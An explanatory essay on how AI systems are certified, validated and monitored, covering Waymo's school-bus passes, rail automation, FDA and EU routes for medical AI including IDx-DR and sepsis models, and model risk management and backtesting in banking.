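American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and remain stopped while children cross. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation on 17 October.

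On 5 November Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that it had updated its cars' software. According to the district's letter, quoted by School Bus Fleet, the cars then illegally passed school buses five more times. The district had counted 19 illegal passes by early December (Michigan Public, 2025). On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling the software of 3,067 vehicles. It maintained that updates in place by 17 November had already improved the cars' behaviour and that no pass had caused a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

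The passes continued after the recall. By 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, the district had documented 23 passes (Education Week, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

Waymo's injury statistics could not have predicted this behaviour, because they do not count passes that end without a collision. A review of traffic law would have identified the requirement to stop, but not which buses the software would misjudge. If a car wrongly passed one stopped bus in 200, a track test with 20 buses would miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. On the road, 600 encounters would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, and a large fleet can accumulate that many quickly.

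Somebody still has to recognise the failures, because a car that wrongly classifies a bus's signals as off will record the pass as correct driving. The cameras on Austin's buses supplied the missing evidence because they did not rely on the car's classification. Waymo could have arranged a similar check before launching the service, by comparing its logs with bus-camera footage and counting passes per stopped bus. This evidence seems the most likely to have predicted the problem.

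A test of the car's perception alone might not have predicted every case. In the 12 January incident that the NTSB is examining, the car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to Land Line. Such a test would not have measured that worker's error rate.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and they may be, but a comparison requires the number of stopped buses its cars met, as well as their 23 passes, and the same two figures for human drivers.

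### Confirmation bias in safety cases

A safety case for these cars could have included the claim that they stop for school buses, with many successful stops as evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned since 2011 that the format encourages this kind of error. People assigned to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wants analysts to assume instead that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm.

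Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Its operators had commissioned a safety case that was supposed to find such hazards. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A robotaxi company with a low injury rate could easily make the same assumption.

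Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can look for what the developer missed. Suppose one safety case in ten has a serious gap, and a friendly reviewer passes every sound case and 80 per cent of the faulty ones. A pass then raises the probability that a case is sound from 90 per cent to only about 92. If an independent assessor passes every sound case but just 20 per cent of the faulty ones, a pass raises it to about 98 per cent. Formal independence therefore helps only if it leads the assessor to find more faults.

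Even an audit done in good faith may examine the wrong thing. Waymo reports that an outside auditor found its remote-assistance programme consistent with industry best practice, but an audit of training and procedures does not measure how often workers make errors such as misreading a picture of a bus.

UL 4600 therefore requires *safety performance indicators* as well as independent assessment. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a limit. For the school buses, the claim might be that the car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false, and the developer must revise the argument even if nobody has been hurt. This is a good reply to Leveson's objection because the developer must state in advance what would count against the safety case. But it works only if someone thought to include the relevant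 claim and the measurement can detect the car's own mistakes.

### Certification throughout a system's life

A certificate issued once cannot account for later indicators, software updates or new cities. A team led by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin proposes *lifelong certification*, also called dynamic certification, which would keep revising the uses for which a system is acceptable and the conditions under which it is acceptable. Levy (2026), in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*, compares the idea to clinical trials, which begin with limited use and expand as evidence accumulates.

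A robotaxi's first approval might cover one district in daylight. The authority could allow night driving after enough safe miles, and driving during school hours after a satisfactory record of encounters with school buses. If that record worsened, it could withdraw permission for school hours without stopping the rest of the service. In Austin, the school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away during those hours.

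Ufuk Topcu directs the project, which involves six universities and has three lines of work. The first studies how to record what designers, operators and users regard as safe, and how those expectations change. The second develops verification methods for systems that keep learning, so that engineers can still state a safety margin after each change. The third studies how quickly a guarantee weakens as a system moves away from the conditions in which engineers tested it.

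The last of these is the hardest and the most important for a car entering a new city. Safe miles in Phoenix are some evidence of safety in Atlanta, but there is no accepted formula for how much. The project has not produced a standard, and its planned test cases are firefighting on ships and clearing underwater mines, not road traffic. A lifelong scheme would also need an authority with the staff and data to keep making decisions. IIHS considers the current American reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion, and Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every crash report unsustainable as fleets grow.

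### Trains on closed and open track

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades without having to recognise pedestrians, because barriers keep people and vehicles off the track. *Safety First* (Lauthier, 2026), a set of slides by a rail practitioner, puts their traffic at 25 million passengers a day. One operator usually runs both the trains and the infrastructure, and the trains have similar performance. A conventional control system tracks each train's position and keeps enough distance between trains. Engineers can derive that distance from speeds and braking rates, much as they did for the hand-written car controller.

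The rail industry has four grades of automation. In the first, a person drives the train. In the second, the train drives itself between stations while a person watches the track. The third has no driver but may have an attendant aboard, and the fourth needs no staff on the train. On a closed metro, fences and platform doors help keep the track clear, which removes much of the need for a driver to watch it.

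Ordinary railways have level crossings, open land beside the track and trains from several operators. A driverless train there needs another way to detect a car on the line, and developers are turning to learned systems that combine cameras, radar and laser sensors. A train at 160 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop, so the system would have to recognise an obstacle at that range, perhaps at night or around a bend. Human drivers often cannot do this either, so the authority must decide whether the system has to prevent the collision or only match a good driver.

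Lauthier considers AI exceptionally difficult to certify, without extensive additional controls, at the two highest of the four safety integrity levels used in rail. One solution is to let the AI advise on speed while a conventional protection system, certified at the highest level, can always stop the train. Runtime assurance uses the same arrangement. It works for signals and speed limits, which the protection system receives as inputs, but not for a lorry that only the learned detector has picked up.

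Operators could instead install several detectors with different hardware, models and training data. The program that chooses between their outputs itself becomes safety-critical, and it may have to reject the output of the most accurate detector. Lauthier also recommends freezing a model before use and deciding in advance how much its performance or surroundings may change before it needs recertifying.

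Rail developers are less able than Waymo to support such a system with fleet data, because railways buy trains in small batches and adapt them to each site, while carmakers can draw on large numbers of identical vehicles. A detector that has worked well on one line may have been exposed to few of the crossings, cuttings and animals on the next.

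## Authorising medical AI

Hospitals differ from one another at least as much as railway lines do, and medical regulators have less theory for predicting whether a result from one hospital will hold in the next. An engineer can calculate a car's stopping distance from its speed and deceleration, but a doctor has no equation for predicting what a tumour will do from a patient's age, blood results and genes. Medicine therefore relies on clinical evidence, which researchers gather by trying a treatment or a test on people and counting what happens.

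This habit makes medical regulators fairly comfortable with things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. An ordinary trial can also measure the error rates that matter. A test that misses one case in ten can be useful if doctors miss more, and a few hundred patients are enough to measure that. But the evidence strictly applies only to the kind of patients who took part.

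### Three routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). The maker of a device that uses machine learning normally seeks authorisation through one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, the *predicate*, is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate | Most software that marks suspicious areas on scans |
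| De Novo classification | No predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls written for that type of device | IDx-DR, which detects eye disease |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | The first insulin pump to adjust its own background dose |

A device that enters the market through De Novo can serve as the predicate for later ones, as BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* explains. The first maker carries most of the burden of proof, and its competitors then take the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 510(k) clearances for 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices (96 per cent).

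Requiring each new device to be equivalent to its predicate is weak protection against a slow decline in performance. Suppose reviewers accept a new detector whose sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) is 3 percentage points below its predicate's. If this happens five times in a row, with each new detector serving as the next one's predicate, the last detector could be 15 points less sensitive than the original. Reviewers can prevent this by also comparing new detectors with earlier ones in the chain, but the law requires comparison only with the predicate.

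The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, of every device authorised up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices, or 2.5 per cent, had one, and only three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Industry led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

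These figures probably understate how much testing is done, because makers can run studies without registering them, and many test their software on stored scans with known diagnoses. Such tests may be enough for a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber, but a program that decides who sees a specialist can face very different conditions in a working clinic.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina and a leading cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule. The AI system IDx-DR analyses four photographs of the retinas and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI in any field that the FDA authorised to give a result without a clinician interpreting the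 images.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which was funded by IDx, the system's maker. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and readers at a specialist centre graded these without seeing the AI's results. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

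Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After a preplanned statistical adjustment, the sensitivity (the share of the first group flagged) was 87.2 per cent and the specificity (the share of the second group cleared) was 90.7 per cent. The targets were 85 and 82.5 per cent.

The statistical test was more lenient than those targets, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be a little under the target.

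An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory image set. An assessor relying on that figure would have expected the system to miss 3 sick patients in 100, but in the clinics it missed about 13. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer photographs, a stricter reference standard and a less selective choice of patients. They also note that in earlier studies ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found only 33 to 73 per cent of the cases identified by the same grading standard. A device that misses one case in eight can therefore still be better than the examination it replaces, and the improvement is greater for patients who would otherwise not be examined.

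### One device in two clinics

A patient with a positive result wants to know whether it is right. That depends on the device and also on how common the disease is where the patient lives. If a share π of patients has the disease, the probability that a positive result is correct is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Take two clinics that each test 1,000 people with the same authorised device.

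| | Clinic A, 10% have the disease | Clinic B, 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 87 | 174 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 84 | 74 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 51% | 70% |
| Sick patients missed | 13 | 26 |

In clinic A, nearly half the people sent to a specialist did not need to go. Neither clinic has made a mistake, and both use identical software. In the trial, 173 of 238 positive results (72.7 per cent) were correct, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance. But the researchers had deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Disease was present in 32 per cent of those recruits and 19 per cent of the other participants, so the share of positive results that are correct would usually be lower in a clinic than in the trial.

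The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays fixed, which is only roughly true. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, but only 136 of the 160 with less severe disease (85 per cent). A clinic whose patients have mostly moderate disease will therefore measure a lower sensitivity. For this reason, the FDA's controls for this type of software require the maker to report all these quantities, including the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, for each condition the device detects.

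How staff use the device matters too. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where staff used no drops to widen the pupils and made no second attempt after submitting images to the software. IDx-DR gave a result for only 63.4 per cent of patients, compared with 96.1 per cent in the American trial, where staff could retake photographs and nearly a quarter of patients needed drops. The German patients without a result were also older, averaging over 60, compared with 46 for those with one.

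When the German team got a result, the software rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41 per cent of cases and as less severe in 4.8 per cent. Some of the higher ratings may reflect disease the doctor missed, though the software also graded higher than ophthalmologists who looked at the same photographs. The comparison is not a fair test of the American authorisation, which covers adults without known retinopathy, because the German patients included children and people who had already had laser treatment. But it shows how much a device's performance depends on instructions that a busy ward may not follow.

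### A sepsis model that needed no authorisation

Hospitals also use predictive software that no regulator has reviewed. The best-known example is a model designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its product, and hundreds of hospitals had access to it before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

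Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the septic patients, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. It gave a random septic patient a higher risk score than a random non-septic one 63 per cent of the time, well below the 76 to 83 per cent in Epic's own material. Of the 2,552 septic patients, it identified only 183 whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

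The alerts were often wrong partly because sepsis was uncommon. It occurred in 7 per cent of stays, so even a model that caught every case would be wrong in about 70 per cent of its alerts if it had the specificity measured in Michigan (83 per cent). But low prevalence cannot explain why the model missed patients with sepsis. A hospital could have discovered both problems by running the model on its own records for a few months without showing its alerts to staff.

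Those figures describe a version that Epic has since replaced with a second model, which it advised hospitals to train on their own patients. This should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but it also leaves no single version for an authority to examine. In 2022, FDA guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device. The agency has since authorised dedicated products, including TriVerity in 2025. TriVerity is a blood test whose algorithm helps emergency departments triage patients with suspected sepsis.

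### What recalls reveal

Authorisation does not guarantee that a device will work well in practice. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, about 6 per cent of those studied. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls.

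That last association is some evidence that trials would have prevented the recalls, but not proof, because the untested devices may differ in other ways, such as the size of the company selling them. Recalls are also a poor measure of how often a learned device errs. Unlike a cracked housing, which anyone can see, a missed tumour may look like a clean scan until the patient returns a year later. The errors of the robotaxis that passed school buses could also have gone unnoticed, but the bus cameras supplied an independent record, which few hospitals have. In September 2025 the FDA asked for practical suggestions on measuring how AI devices perform in use and detecting changes in performance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

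### Approving future changes in advance

A maker that learns of such errors will want to retrain its network. Under ordinary American rules, a significant change to a cleared device needs a new submission, which discourages makers from fixing errors. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA review future changes along with the original device. In the plan, the maker describes each change, the data and tests it will use, the scores the new version must reach, the harm the change could cause, and how it will limit that harm.

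The maker of a retinal detector might plan to add a new camera model and retrain the detector on 50,000 images from that camera. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 85 per cent on a sealed test set, with no loss in any age group. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. According to the FDA's clearance letter for UpDoc, a diabetes app, a change that is consistent with the plan legally needs no new notification, but a major change in the intended use does. The retinal detector's maker therefore could not use its plan to start detecting glaucoma.

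The first such plans appeared in 2020, years before Congress wrote them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's current guidance on them dates from August 2025.

A plan's strictness depends on its tests. Suppose a plan requires a sensitivity of 85 per cent on a test set containing 200 sick patients. A retrained network with a true sensitivity of 82 per cent will pass by luck about 16 per cent of the time. If the maker may try ten equally poor versions, each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 80 per cent. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or raises the required score to allow for them. It should also compare each version with the original as well as the previous one, because small declines can add up over successive versions, as they can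 along a chain of predicates.

### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

One part of medicine does have usable equations. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and must supply it themselves. Too little damages the body over years, and too much can kill within hours. In the 1970s and 1980s Richard Bergman and others described the response to insulin with a small model:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*p*₁ + *X*)*G* + *p*₁*G*₀,

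d*X*/d*t* = −*p*₂*X* + *p*₃(*I* − *I*₀).

*G* is the glucose level and *I* the insulin level in the blood, and *G*₀ and *I*₀ are their resting values. *X* is the effect of insulin, which builds up and fades with a delay. The constants *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ differ between people, so engineers can represent a population by drawing many sets of them. In 2008 the FDA accepted a more detailed simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, with 300 virtual patients, as a substitute for animal trials of such controllers.

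A *closed-loop* system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Its hard limits resemble the monitor-and-backup design. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre, and a faulty sensor reads 250 when the true level is 120. A controller aiming for 120 would order 3.25 units, enough to bring the true level to zero if nothing counteracted it. With a cap of one unit per hour, the first hour's insulin lowers the true level to no less than 80, still above the usual warning level of 70. This gives the patient time to notice and check the sensor with a finger-prick, but the cap will not protect them if the fault persists for hours and nobody checks.

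In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first system that adjusts background insulin automatically. Its trial recorded no severe low-glucose episodes in 12,389 patient-days. By the 3/*n* bound, the true rate could still be as high as one episode per patient every 11 years, so the trial result is not very reassuring by itself. The simulations, the dose limits and the return to a preset rate when sensor data fail all strengthen the safety case. In 2019 the agency classified a later controller through De Novo, so competitors can now use the 510(k) route.

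The model does not cover everything. Users of the 670G still had to enter their meals because the equations cannot predict them. Limiting the dose also does not protect a patient whose pump has stopped. In 2024 a phone app for another company's pump kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery, and the FDA reported 224 injuries.

### A language model outside the dosing loop

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, applies the same separation to generative AI. Adults with type 2 diabetes talk to the app by voice or text, report their glucose and symptoms, and receive insulin instructions. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model conducts the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates the dose under a plan the patient's doctor sets. The app reached the market through a 510(k), in the same product category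 as drug dose calculators.

This architecture can be certified, but the language model still supplies the algorithm's inputs. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose even though it is working correctly. Asking the patient to confirm each number on the screen would catch many of these errors. Taking readings directly from a glucose monitor, which UpDoc can also do, would prevent many of them.

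Commentators disagree about whether UpDoc counts as generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* says that no authorised device used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026, while UpDoc advertises itself as the first with a patient-facing large language model. The disagreement may depend on whether UpDoc's conversation with patients is part of the regulated function. Either way, the FDA has not yet cleared a language model to make the medical decision itself.

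### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA's outside advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when they focused on mental health. On 18 August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, though many companies had expected draft guidance. The paper sets no requirements, and the FDA took comments on it until 19 October. Draft guidance on generative AI devices is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The priorities also include a final version of its guidance on AI devices in general, which has been a draft since January 2025.

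The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices grades each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of its examples. Suggesting a skin cream for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone how to adjust their insulin ranks high, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the grade. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

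The FDA proposes to assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses a new doctor. The maker would first test the finished product on up to ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies, staying within its role and calculating doses by weight, and then confirm the results in settings closer to practice. The options range from using old patient records to running the system silently beside doctors to conducting a prospective trial, though the FDA might not always require a trial.

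Examiners trust a medical exam partly because people who pass it usually have many other abilities it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood. A language model may pass without these abilities, which weakens the analogy. Clinical confirmation could expose some of these gaps, so the scheme's value will depend on how often the FDA insists on the more demanding forms of confirmation.

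The paper's most important question is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics, which would gain business from easier market entry, supports the exchange because a trial tests one frozen version, while monitoring continues through every update. That is an advantage for a product built on another company's model, which may change without notice. But monitoring detects harm only after patients have suffered it, and only if somebody checks whether the outputs were correct.

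### Prescriptions without a prescriber

Utah is already trying something close to that exchange. The state can suspend its own rules for companies that test AI under supervision. Since January 2026 it has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs, excluding opioids, injections and stimulants for attention disorders. A doctor must review the first 250 decisions for each class of drug before the system may act alone, according to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*.

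Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that, in early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend about 65 renewals in every 1,000 requests that a doctor would not have approved. Nobody has published how often two doctors would disagree about the same requests, so it is hard to say whether 65 is a lot. In October a doctor was still approving every renewal.

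A second company, Nolla Health, began writing first-time acne prescriptions on 5 October. Its app analyses a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and those for the next 400 within about a week afterwards. After that, a physician reviews at least 10 per cent of prescriptions each month.

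If reviewers found no serious error among those 500 patients, the 3/*n* bound would put the rate below 0.6 per cent. Suppose the rate were really 0.1 per cent and the app then treated 1,000 patients a month. Reviewers checking 100 of them each month would need about 30 months to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one serious error. By then, the app would have made serious errors with about 30 patients. That may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be much harder to defend for the blood pressure and diabetes drugs in Doctronic's pilot.

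Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic, and the state removed two drugs from the list. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Neither pilot amounts to certification. Utah states on its website that taking part does not mean the state has "approved, endorsed, certified, or vouched for the product" (quoted in The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*).

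### Device law and AI law in Europe

In the EU, a maker of medical AI must satisfy two laws, one of which is the Medical Device Regulation. Under this regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an accredited private company called a *notified body* must examine the maker's evidence. IDx-DR has a CE mark as a class IIa device.

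Under the AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to examine it. The Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight to the clinical evidence that device law already requires. From August 2028, the same notified body will check compliance with both laws in one procedure. The maker of the retinal detector would have to show how often the detector is right and that its training images represent the intended patients.

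The AI Act also has a counterpart to the American change plan. If a maker describes future changes to a learning system in its first application, and the notified body accepts them, making those changes does not require a new assessment. Makers have complained about having to follow two sets of rules, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed leaving medical devices mostly to their own sector's law, as the Act already does with cars and aircraft.

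## Validating AI models in finance

A bank can usually start using a new model to approve loans or detect fraud without asking an authority first, because finance relies mostly on continuing supervision. Banks validate their own models and supervisors check how well they do it, but nobody certifies most of the models. This is easier to defend in finance than in aviation, because a bad lending model usually loses money, and the bank can hold spare capital to absorb the loss. Supervisors do approve some of the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, which is the closest finance comes to certification.

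### Model risk management

*Model risk* is the harm that can result from a wrong model or from misusing a sound one. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage this risk. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The British counterpart is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024.

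Both documents describe the same basic practice. The bank keeps an *inventory* of its models, with enough information to understand each one's risks. Before a model's first use, people independent enough to be objective normally *validate* it by checking its reasoning, data and results. The bank then *monitors* the model by comparing its predictions with what happens, and adjusts or rebuilds it if it gets worse. Machine learning makes all three steps harder.

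To keep an inventory of its models, a bank has to decide what counts as one model. If a single language model drafts letters, summarises loan files and answers customers, the bank could list it once or three times. Participants at a roundtable of 10 banks and building societies held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) agreed that early AI experiments had exposed gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation.

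British banks must also record each model's *operating boundaries*, which the Prudential Regulation Authority defines as the range of the data used to fit the model, including how the variables moved together. For example, a mortgage model's data may include interest rates of 6 per cent and unemployment of 9 per cent, but never both at once. These boundaries resemble a car's operational design domain. They are hard to use when a model has many inputs. If a bank draws them around the middle 99 per cent of values for each of 200 independent inputs, about 87 per cent of applicants will fall outside on at least one input.

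Validators can read a conventional loan model's formula and check, for instance, that more debt raises the predicted risk, but they cannot do this with a neural network's weights. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from regulated firms thought traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. SR 26-2 already lets validators use interpretability measures or comparisons with other models where checking the theory behind a model is less practical, though the models compared may share an error.

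Monitoring is slow in lending because a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within 12 months has to wait a year for its first complete results. It also sees results only for the people it approved, so it rarely learns that it refused someone who would have repaid. A model that retrains itself every day would change hundreds of times while the bank waited. Under SS1/23, banks should compare such a model's outputs from before and after each material change with actual outcomes. This includes changes that become material gradually.

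The new American guidance is less demanding than the British principles. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and *agentic* AI, which carries out sequences of actions by itself. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, welcomes the removal of rules that did not fit language models but objects that nothing replaced them. The British principles apply whatever the technology. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record complaints from members of the advisory group that banks often class generative systems as high-risk under SS1/23, which leaves little room to adapt the controls to each use.

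### Reasons for refusing a loan

Lenders may also have to tell applicants why a model turned them down. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal, at least on request. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

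Conventional scorecards make the reasons for a rejection easy to find. Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and a typical applicant scores 650. A missed payment always lowers the score by 40 points, and a high card balance by 25. An otherwise typical applicant with both problems scores 585 and is rejected, mainly because of the missed payment.

A network may combine the two problems in a more complex way. Suppose either one alone lowers the score to 640, but both together lower it to 560. The missed payment then accounts for 10 points if the lender considers it first and 80 if second. *Shapley values*, a common method of explanation, average over the possible orders and assign 45 points to each problem. That division is fair, but the applicant can't tell from it that fixing either problem would be enough, which is what they most need to know.

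A lender can meet its duty to explain and still have a poor model, because the explanation describes how the model reached its score, and only repayment records can show whether the score was accurate. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the April changes also withdrew 1997 guidance for American examiners on credit scoring models.

### The Basel test of market-risk models

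The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and supervisors, writes standards that countries adopt into their own law. Under these standards, a bank may use its own model to calculate the capital it needs against trading losses, but only if its supervisor approves. The bank must then keep passing a test. Each day it uses the model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1 per cent of days, and supervisors count how often the actual loss was larger during the last 250 trading days. If this happened on more than 4 days, the bank leaves the green zone and supervisors raise the multiplier they use to calculate its capital requirement.

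If the true probability of exceeding the limit is *p* and the days are independent, the probability of at most 4 exceedances is

Σ C(250, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 4,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The table compares a correct model with one whose limit covers only 97 per cent of days, so that losses exceed it three times as often as they should.

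| Exceedances in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Probability if true coverage is 99% | Probability if true coverage is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 1.5 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 (amber) | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more (red) | 2 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The bad model passes about one time in eight, and the correct model fails about one time in nine. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but also fail more correct ones. More data would reduce both errors. A limit of 14 exceedances over 1,000 days would fail a correct model about 8 per cent of the time and pass the bad one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then both the bank's investments and the market may have changed.

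The test needs only the model's outputs, so supervisors could apply it to a neural network as easily as to a formula. It is also crude, because a loss that exceeds the limit by a thousand dollars counts the same as one that exceeds it by a billion. Trading days are also not independent. Turbulent days tend to come together, so a model can have a clean record through several calm years and then fail repeatedly within weeks. Losses at the Swiss bank UBS exceeded the limit dozens of times in 2008.

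### Why markets are harder to predict than roads

A pattern in share prices, unlike a car's stopping distance, may disappear once people know about it, because traders buy the shares it favours and so raise their price. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 published patterns that had predicted share returns. Returns from these patterns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. The first fall suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck. The further fall after publication suggests that investors had read the research and traded on it.

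Firms that use the same model can also fail together. Suppose twenty funds each sell when the market has fallen by 5 per cent, and each fund's sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. If bad news causes a 5 per cent fall, all twenty sell and the total fall is 15 per cent. If the funds instead have different limits, at 5 per cent, 6 per cent and so on up to 24 per cent, only the first fund sells and the fall stops at 5.5 per cent. In both cases, a validator at any one fund would see the same harmless rule, which lowers the price by half a percentage point.

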